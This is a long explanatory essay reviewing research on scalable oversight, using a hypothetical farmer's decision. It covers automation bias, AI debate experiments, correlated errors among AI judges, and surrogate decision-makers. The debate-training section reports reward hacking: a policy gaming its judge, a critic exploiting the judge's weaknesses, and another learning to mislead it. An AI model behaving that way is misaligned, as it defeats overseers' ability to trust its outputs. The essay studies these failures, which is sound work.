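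Warnings can help specialists catch an AI's errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, again with errors planted in three. Some of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average of three other AI models' ratings of the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The light only showed where to be careful, so these physicians must have known, or been able to find out, what was wrong. It would not warn of an error that all the models share.

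Specialists who answer before seeing the AI's answer can't be influenced by it. If the dermatologists' first answers had stood, they would have been right in 48 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, a catch rate of 52% instead of 34%. But they would also have lost the 110 corrections they made because of the AI. A blind opinion is therefore more useful for flagging possible errors than for deciding the answer, and someone would still have to settle each disagreement. Many of the flags would be false, since the AI was right in 171 (78%) of the 219 decisions where only one of the two was right.

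The specialist should also not know that an AI has looked at the case. Jabbour and colleagues tested a version in which clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the AI's doubtful predictions. Accuracy recovered only to 55%, still below the 62% clinicians reached without AI, though that difference could be chance. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The AI still affected these clinicians' decisions, although designers of systems that learn to defer usually assume that the person taking over will decide as if the AI weren't there.

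In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The rate was the same under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra work.

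Paying specialists to find errors could get them to make that effort and put in some of the missing hours, but none of these medical experiments were designed to test this. It would suit mathematics, where other people can confirm an error once someone points it out. A hydrologist who got a bonus for every objection would object more often, so she would also need to lose money for false alarms, and nobody could tell which alarms were false until the fields had failed or survived. A bonus also wouldn't give her knowledge she lacks.

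### What would settle the matter

A specialist improves on accepting everything the AI recommends only if she prevents more mistakes than she adds:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the specialist's catch rate, and f is the share of the AI's good recommendations that the specialist turns into mistakes. For the dermatologists, e was 12.5%, c was 34% and f was 10.4%, so they prevented mistakes in 4.2% of decisions and added them in 9.1%. If the AI's error rate fell to 2% and their catch rate stayed the same, they would add more mistakes than they prevented if f were above about 0.7%.

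An experiment to settle the question would measure both c and f as the AI's lead over the specialists grows. It would use questions that the AI answers better than they do on average, but whose answers can be checked independently, such as old drainage forecasts for fields that have since failed or survived. The errors should be the AI's own. Researchers would randomly assign specialists to see the AI's recommendation, work without it, have more time or earn a bonus for each confirmed error, then repeat the experiment with stronger models. If c stayed well above Ana's 10% and f stayed low, the case for the specialist would hold. If c fell towards 10% under all these working conditions, the critics would be right that handing a question to a specialist only moves the problem.

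Such an experiment would have to be large. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 40% catch rate takes about 100 AI errors in each group of specialists. Producing 100 errors takes 500 questions per group if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and 5,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

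## Do people judge more accurately after hearing AI advisers argue?

The judge of a debate can leave much of the work of spotting an AI's mistakes to the opposing adviser, whereas a specialist has to spot them herself. Irving and colleagues left the test of whether this helps to experiments, most of which have used questions with a known answer. These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one AI adviser argue for one answer. In many of them, the researchers choose the answer the adviser must defend, and it is wrong half the time.

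### Early experiments with a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments, whose results varied with the design. In 2022, short debates about long reading passages failed to make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models helped both people and weaker models in the same kind of setting, and that judges did better with more persuasive debaters.

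In these experiments, the judge could become more accurate simply by hearing quotations from a text she hadn't read. That is useful, but it differs from helping her understand a hard problem when she already has all the details. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on problems where the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. Judges who heard a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges answering alone, and debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

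Ana's case involves both kinds of help. Her advisers may have read river records she has never seen, and a debate would bring the important ones to her attention. But she could read every record and still not be able to tell whether the flood model uses them properly.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles.

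Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, then either read a debate between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or consulted a single copy. The advisers had reference sources to cite, and the judge could ask questions over three rounds. Each format had 448 sessions.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, in which people heard only one adviser, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, those who heard a debate ended up 15 percentage points more accurate than those who heard one adviser. Among sceptics the gap was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by about 7 points after a debate, so the gaps differed because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate.

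Accuracy changed little overall under consultancy because a large gain and a large loss nearly cancelled out. The published figures imply that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the single adviser defended the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended the wrong one. People tended to move towards the adviser's answer, which was wrong about half the time.

People also had a better sense of how much they knew after a debate than after a consultancy, in which they heard only one adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said "50% sure" would score 0.25. The debate judges scored 0.231, while the consultancy judges scored 0.335, worse than if they had always said they were guessing.

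### People who start with a false belief

The COVID-19 judges were already right more often than not. Carro and colleagues studied judges who, in many cases, began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Their experiments, published in October 2026, had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements consistent with those beliefs, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Next, they either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and answered the specific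 question again. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal.

| Advice | General belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| One adviser | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| One adviser | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Overall, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. Each question had two options, so guessing would be right half the time. The debate group started below 50% because a false general belief pointed people towards the false specific statement.

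The 16-point gain is therefore less impressive than it seems. With 92 people, the margin of error around 57.6% is about 10 points either way, so the final score alone doesn't rule out guessing. The debate group also finished only 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be chance. It had started with a lower score, so it had more mistakes to correct.

But the debate did more than make people unsure. If it had only reduced them to guessing, accuracy among people with a true general belief would have fallen from 62% towards 50%. Instead, it rose to 70%. In the whole debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Under consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

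Confidence was a better guide after a debate. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who answered a question after reading a debate about it, leaving out those who later deliberated with AI models. About 61% of this pool were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher. Ana could act on a debate only if it leaves her fairly sure, and otherwise look for more evidence. She would still be wrong about a quarter of the time when she acted.

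In another version, participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate. They may have learned something about the topic, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources and did not have experts check them.

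### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues' best results came from combining several people's answers. After the experiment, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, weighting the votes gave the right answer in 47 groups instead of 45, which is too small a difference to show that it works better.

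The majority's accuracy is about what Condorcet's theorem predicts. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Three independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority 63% of the time. The debate produced most of the improvement over initial accuracy, and voting added a few points.

Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In a separate experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Another group deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that increase could be due to chance.

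AI judges improved less consistently. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In another set of tests, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief and others a true one, then formed panels. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voting by majority rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could also be chance, and seven copies were not significantly better than three.

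Making the three copies agree on an answer reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven judges built from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate. Seven copies of one model did not improve, perhaps because they made the same errors. The mixed judges also had different simulated personalities, so the experiment can't show whether the variety of models or of personalities helped.

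### When one critique is enough

A full debate takes time to read, and much of it may be unnecessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simpler arrangement on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed as the critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. Neither copy had to defend an answer it believed was wrong. In the consultancy version, the proposer argued for its own answer.

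The researchers scored the judges by giving equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no difference in the other two. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same.

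That is a rise in the share of the AI's errors that judges catch. If an AI like Ana's is wrong on 20 questions out of 100, a judge who gained 10 percentage points would catch 2 more of those errors.

Two conditions held in the successful pairings and failed in the others. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges tended to summarise the objection instead. For example, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model, and found that it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. Because both conditions failed together and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself.

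The critic's first message produced nearly all of the benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only that message reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A second adviser arguing independently helped less than the critic in the one successful pairing where the researchers tried it. So Ana might get most of the value of a debate by asking another AI to look for a mistake in the first one's forecast, then checking the objection. She can go and look if the other AI objects that the river gauge is on the wrong side of the weir, but if it objects that the model handles soil saturation badly, she may be able to do no more than the judges who only summarised.

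### Advisers who are allowed to agree

The advisers in a standard debate keep defending their answers even after hearing a good reason to change. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested letting them cooperate. Two strong models answered difficult exam questions, and the researchers kept those where the models gave different answers and one was right. The models then looked for the exact point they disagreed on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

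Averaged over 12 combinations of advisers, judges and question sets, judges were right 62.1% of the time after a cooperative exchange, 57.0% after two advisers argued separately without responding to each other, and 49.2% after a debate. Judges without advice were right about 20% of the time, so all three kinds of advice helped a lot. But a judge who tossed a coin between the two advisers' answers would have been right half the time, so the debates did not help judges choose between them.

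When the advisers cooperated, they eventually agreed on nearly every question, and the main AI judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge therefore contributed little, and its accuracy was roughly that of the advisers after they had conferred. Accepting the answer of the stronger adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than cooperation. Cooperation's advantage over debate also disappeared in a test with stronger judges.

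Ana would find the wrong answers especially hard to notice, because two advisers who had started out disagreeing would present her with a shared conclusion. On questions like these, that conclusion would be wrong in more than a third of cases. The advisers could reduce this danger by showing Ana their original answers and what changed each adviser's mind, though she would still have to judge whether it was a good reason. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers reason honestly.

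### How presentation affects the verdict

A judge can decide for a bad reason even when everyone in a debate sticks to the facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, with 369 people acting as judges in October 2026. Each judge read one debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects. The advisers knew the story, but the judges learned about it only from them.

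When one side changed its presentation in ways that had nothing to do with who was guilty, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. The researchers selected debates that were likely to show an effect, so the figure is better evidence that people can be swayed than of how often ordinary advisers would sway them.

Speaking order was associated with a larger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the correct side always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so part of the gap may exist because the stories where it spoke first were easier to solve. The direction of any order effect is also uncertain, because an earlier study that Carro and colleagues cite found a bias in favour of the second speaker.

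If the two groups were about equal in size, as planned, overall accuracy was about 52%. People did little better than guess, even though the debaters had given them a story they hadn't read. Those who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave reasons. Physical evidence may be a better guide, or the people who noticed it may have been better judges to begin with.

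Debate might at least help with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Carro and colleagues report that in a 2024 experiment by Shi and colleagues, people saw AI-generated debates between several characters on controversial issues. The debates changed beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, but they offered some protection to people especially prone to the bias.

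### Training an AI by debate

Debate could also help Ana without her reading one, if training with debate made her AI more accurate. A common way to train an AI is to reward it when another model rates its answers highly. The trained model can then learn to get high ratings without being right, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. In the debate version, a critic argued that the answer was wrong and received a higher reward when the judge agreed. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

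Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

The result depended on strict limits on how much the critic could write. Without them, the critic soon won almost every time by exploiting weaknesses in the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the debaters. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to persuade the judge of the true verdict, whatever that verdict was. This critic learned slowly, although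 a separate test showed that it could learn to recognise correct solutions.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from differences in what the judges lacked. In the hidden-text experiments, the judge lacked the evidence, and an adviser could supply it in a sentence. Carro and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. Their human judges knew little about supersonic flight, so they learned something new from the debate. The AI judges had probably seen the facts in training and were already right about 80% of the time when nobody had given them a false belief, so a debate had less to add. But supplying evidence isn't always enough. In the detective stories, each side could fit the same evidence to its own suspect.

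Another difference is that the single adviser in the experiments with people had to defend the wrong answer about half the time, which makes consultancy a weak comparison for debate. A real adviser would normally recommend the answer it thought was right. Suppose Ana's AI is right on 80% of questions, and people react to it as they did to the adviser in the COVID-19 experiment. They would be right 84% of the time when the AI was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong, for an overall accuracy of 75% (0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 37%). That is higher than the 70% that people reached after a debate, but lower than the 80% they would get by accepting everything the AI said.

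By this calculation, the single adviser is the better choice once it is right more than about 70% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the claims would differ and people would probably trust a reliable adviser more. But it means an experiment in which debate beats consultancy doesn't show that Ana should replace an AI that is usually right with two that must disagree. Elasky and colleagues' results are more useful here, because their single adviser defended its own answer and the critic still helped in three of five pairings.

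The judge's ability matters too. Judges have little to learn from advisers who are no better than they are, or from an argument they are too weak to follow. Carro and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, since the small models became less accurate. But people did benefit, though they were presumably furthest behind the debaters. One possible reason is that the debaters' claims about supersonic flight were easy to understand, even for someone who could not have produced them. Whether a debate helps Ana may therefore depend more on whether she can check the point her advisers end up disputing than on how much they know.

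### Questions without a known answer

In all these experiments, researchers could score a judge's answer as right or wrong. Even the COVID-19 claims, which people argue about bitterly, could be checked against the scientific literature. Ana's question about values has no established answer to check against, and debate researchers have barely studied questions like it.

Carro and colleagues know of one exception among debate experiments, their own earlier 2025 study, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. It used subjective questions and found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for a position they already favoured than when they argued against it.

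That tendency could help the judge on a factual question if the AI's beliefs are usually true, but it is more worrying on a value question. Suppose both of Ana's advisers are copies of a model that leans towards conserving wetlands. The one arguing for the lease would make the better case, and Ana might move towards the model's values while believing she had heard two equal sides. Giving each adviser the same number of words would not correct this.

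The 2025 study can show what influences a verdict, but not whether the verdict is good. Carro and colleagues likewise say that, on subjective questions in general, an experiment could find that a debate changed people's minds without showing that they judged better afterwards. Kenton and colleagues expect training by debate to be harder on such questions, because a judge has no firm truth to test a plausible or flattering argument against.

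### Testing debate on a person's own values

An experiment could still learn something useful without knowing the right answer, by checking whether a person's answer depends on things that shouldn't matter to her and whether she keeps it. It could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit people who face a real decision that they haven't yet made, such as whether to lease out land or move closer to their family.
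2. Everyone receives the same checked facts about her options, so that what remains is mostly a question of what she wants.
3. Each person says which option she prefers and how sure she is.
4. The researchers assign her at random to a debate between two AI advisers, a conversation with one adviser, a written list of considerations on both sides, or the same amount of time to think alone.
5. In the debate group, they also choose at random which side speaks first.
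6. Each person answers again straight afterwards and once more a month later, before acting on her decision.

The clearest test is whether the order of speaking changes people's choices. If 60% of people chose to keep the land when its advocate spoke first and only 50% did when its advocate spoke second, the order would have changed the choice of about one person in ten. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 385 people for each order, or 770 in the debate group alone, but Liu and colleagues had 369 people in total.

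Asking people again a month later shows whether the debate helped them reach a view they could keep. Researchers would compare the share who gave the same answer both times after a debate with the share among people who thought alone. If the true shares were 80% and 70%, they would need about 290 people in each group to detect the difference. They should ask again before anyone acts, because living with a choice can change what a person values.

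A lasting answer isn't necessarily Ana's own, since a persuasive adviser could also leave a lasting impression, so both measures are needed. If people gave the same answers whichever side spoke first, and kept them more often than people who thought alone, there would be some reason to let AI advisers debate a question like Ana's in front of her. If their answers lasted but depended on who spoke first, those answers would have come from the debate rather than their own judgment, and Ana would do better with the written list.

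## Do judges and AI advisers make the same mistakes?

A second adviser can help Ana only on the questions her first adviser gets wrong. If both learned about drainage from the same flood model, they may be wrong about the same fields, and she would mistake their agreement for confirmation. This problem grows with the correlation between the advisers' errors, which researchers can measure.

### What overlapping errors cost

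Some members of a panel will be wrong on any given question, and the share who are wrong varies from one question to the next. The variance of that share is

(1/K) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r]

- K is the number of members.
- e is each member's chance of being wrong.
- r is the correlation between any two members' errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong together.

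If e is below one half, a smaller variance generally makes a wrong majority less likely. A panel of K members has the same variance as K / [1 + (K − 1)r] independent members, a number that never exceeds 1/r. With five members and r at 0.5, the bracket equals 3, so the variance is three-fifths of a single member's, the same as for 5/3, or about 1.7, independent members.

| Error correlation (r) | Worth of 5 members | Worth of 25 members | Upper limit |
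|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

For two equally accurate advisers answering yes-or-no questions, r also determines how often one is right when the other is wrong. That probability is (1 − e)(1 − r), where e is each adviser's error rate. If each is wrong 20% of the time, the probability is 80% when their errors are unrelated (r = 0) and 40% when r is 0.5. Ana would see the advisers disagree on those questions, but she would still have to work out which one to believe.

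The simplest overlap is a blind spot everyone shares. If it covers 20% of questions, a panel of any size can get at most 80% right, as in the earlier example of a panel with misleading evidence.

### How alike AI models' mistakes are

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) used the variance formula to explain why combining AI judges into juries helped so little. Small AI models, given the reference answers, judged whether other models had answered exam-style questions correctly. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible three-judge juries drawn from the top five judges, the best was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 percentage points that could easily be chance. Seven of the ten did worse than the best judge alone.

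Laddha and colleagues blame mistakes that the judges share, but some of these may be scoring errors, since an error in the answer key would make every judge look wrong on the same question. On one test of everyday reasoning, all five top judges scored between 79% and 80%, which is odd because they could see the right answer.

Faulty answer keys don't explain all the overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors on rough numerical estimates correlated at 0.59. At that level, 30 estimates are worth fewer than two independent ones. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, too few to explain most of the correlation.

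Using AI advisers from different companies doesn't stop them from making the same mistakes either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had been equally accurate individually but independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Answers were scored against the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

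Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, whereas picking wrong options at random would give 33%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for questions about Colombian law. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

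Ana needs a forecast, so *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closest to her case. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters.

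By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although it measured how far responses drifted on 62 tasks, not whether answers were wrong. In Kohli's experiment, versions of Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair, at 0.60. Two advisers can evidently be nearly independent on one kind of task and very similar on another.

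### Whether similarity grows with capability

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this.

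Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for each model's developer and, where known, its underlying design and size. Both papers date from 2025, so they don't cover the newest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among their main group of ten AI judges, making the group equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The errors overlapped more among the most accurate frontier models.

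The causes are less certain. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that points to shared training text, similar alignment methods, and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output.

Better models can still leave Ana better off, even if their errors are more correlated. Suppose each adviser's error rate falls from 20% to 5% while the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Both would then be wrong on the same question 3.6% of the time, down from 10.4%. But the second adviser would be right on only 29% of the first one's errors, down from 48%, so a larger share of the remaining errors would go unnoticed.

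Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. If Ana used an AI to judge a debate, the AI might favour the adviser whose mistakes were more like its own.

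### Juries for AI debates

In February 2026 Voudouris proposed "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge an AI debate, on the condition that the jurors should not share a bias. This condition matters more in a debate than on an ordinary panel because the debaters choose which arguments the jurors hear.

Suppose each juror would fall for 20% of the misleading arguments a debater could use. If the jurors' weaknesses are unrelated, about 6% of those arguments would fool at least three of five jurors. A debater who searched through 50 arguments would expect to find about three that work. With 25 jurors, only about 1 in 2,700 arguments would fool a majority. But if all the jurors fall for the same arguments, 20% will work on a jury of any size.

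In the October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, voting helped people a little and AI judges hardly at all. When similar AI judges deliberated, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The reverse happened on panels of different models, which supports Voudouris's emphasis on diversity.

### Evidence that only looks independent

The same problem can affect the evidence within a single argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator method can make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, but a judge's answers can't show that the pieces are independent. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out what happens if they aren't.

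Suppose each of five well readings on Ana's farm has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. If all five readings come from one faulty probe, the majority will be wrong once in 100 cases, and using that probe in more wells won't help. Checking any single reading would show the same 1% error rate in both situations. According to the post, if errors have a correlation of even 0.01, no number of readings is worth more than 100 independent ones.

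This arithmetic is right, but the post presents total failure as the worst case, and partial failure can be worse. Suppose a fault corrupts three of the five readings, chosen at random, in 1.67% of cases. Each reading is still wrong only 1% of the time, but the majority is wrong 1.67% of the time. With many readings and a fault that corrupts just over half of them, the majority's error rate approaches 2%.

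AI models can all fail on the same few questions even when their average correlation is modest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a frontier group were wrong on about 3% of questions, far more often than their average correlation would suggest. The estimate rests on only 22 such questions in two tests, but the excess remained when the researchers kept only one model per provider.

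### Second readings in medicine

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, pooled studies of double reading in which someone settled the readers' disagreements. A second reading increased the number of cancers found by between 2% and 15%, and slightly reduced the number of women called back for more tests.

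To turn this into a catch rate, we have to assume how many cancers one reader finds. If one reader finds 80 out of 100, the second reading adds between 2 and 12 of the 20 that the first reader missed. An equally skilled second reader whose misses were unrelated to the first reader's would have found 16. Some cancers barely show on a mammogram, so both readers miss them, and whoever settles disagreements sometimes dismisses a correct finding.

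Second opinions can change a diagnosis more often when the new doctor also has new information. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the original and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom other clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis was clearly different in 21% of cases, more precise in 66% and the same in 12%. These patients' clinicians had already sought help, so diagnoses would probably change less often in ordinary cases. The comparison also doesn't prove that the later diagnosis was always right.

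### Making advisers less alike

Ana could look for advisers with different training and sources, such as one hydrologist who works from test wells and another who works from old harvest records. Each would see less of the evidence and might be less accurate alone. Three advisers who always agree and are right 80% of the time are no more accurate together than one of them. If three advisers are fully independent, their majority view is right more than 80% of the time as long as each is right more than about 71% of the time. Ana could therefore accept a drop of almost nine points in each adviser's accuracy in exchange for full independence, but a larger drop would leave her worse off.

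Asking advisers for separate first answers takes fewer resources and stops them from copying each other, but it still requires a second full consultation and someone's time to settle disagreements. If the advisers never talk afterwards, they also lose the chance to share what they know. Separate answers can't remove errors that come from common training. The AI models in Kohli's tests answered separately, and their mistakes still overlapped.

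Ana could also choose an adviser who tends to dissent, but dissent alone isn't enough. A coin toss is useless even though its errors are unrelated to anyone else's, and an adviser who objected to everything would only give her more false alarms to investigate. She needs someone who has often been right when the AI was wrong, which she can only find out from a record of how both did on the same questions.

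### Testing whether two advisers are independent enough

Kohli suggests treating a panel's verdict with caution if the panel is equivalent to fewer than half as many independent members. For a panel of five, that means a correlation above 0.25. The rule doesn't work for a pair, which can never fall below half because even two identical advisers are equivalent to one independent adviser.

A better test for Ana starts with the error rate she can accept when both advisers agree. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, their shared answer will be wrong 6% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, it will be wrong 14% of the time, not much better than asking one adviser. To keep the error rate below 10%, the correlation must be below about 0.22, which means the second adviser repeats fewer than 37.5% of the first one's errors.

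Checking this would take about 1,000 old drainage questions with known outcomes, none of which the AI advisers could have seen in training. One adviser would be wrong on about 200 of them. If the other was also wrong on no more than 62 of those, a result that low would be unlikely if the true overlap were above the limit. Ana couldn't collect such a record herself, but a farming association or a public agency could, and it would have to repeat the test when either AI changed.

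Even a good track record may not reveal an assumption that hasn't failed yet, such as that winters will stay as wet as they were over the past 30 years. Before relying on two advisers' agreement, Ana should ask each separately which rainfall records and flood model it used. If both name the same ones, she should give their two forecasts little more weight than one.

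## How accurately do experts and proxies answer for another person?

Ana's sister has known her all her life and might offer to say how much the lease is worth to Ana. A well reading can't confirm the sister's answer, but medical researchers have spent decades testing how accurately relatives answer as proxies for patients.

### Relatives answering for patients

Researchers can't check a proxy's answer with an unconscious patient, so they test proxies on people who can still speak for themselves. In *Substituted judgment*, a 1991 study, chronically ill older patients said whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and if they had progressive dementia. The researchers compared these decisions with the views of close relatives and doctors.

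*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies that tested proxies on imaginary cases. In one, patients had to imagine being in a coma after a stroke, unable to breathe without a machine, and say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Their proxies separately predicted their answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. The proxies were right 68% of the time.

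Shalowitz and colleagues report that several studies found doctors even less accurate. A doctor evidently can't tell whether a particular patient would want a treatment just from knowing what it does.

Proxies' accuracy varies widely from study to study. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed research on proxies for people who had dementia or were asked to imagine having it. Accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, and about half the results fell between 64% and 75%. Both extremes came from one experiment with only 14 pairs, in which all the proxies who had seen a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description.

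### Whether it helps to choose the proxy or talk beforehand

Patients can name their own proxy instead of leaving the choice to the law, and they can tell that person what they want. In the 2006 review, neither step made proxies more accurate.

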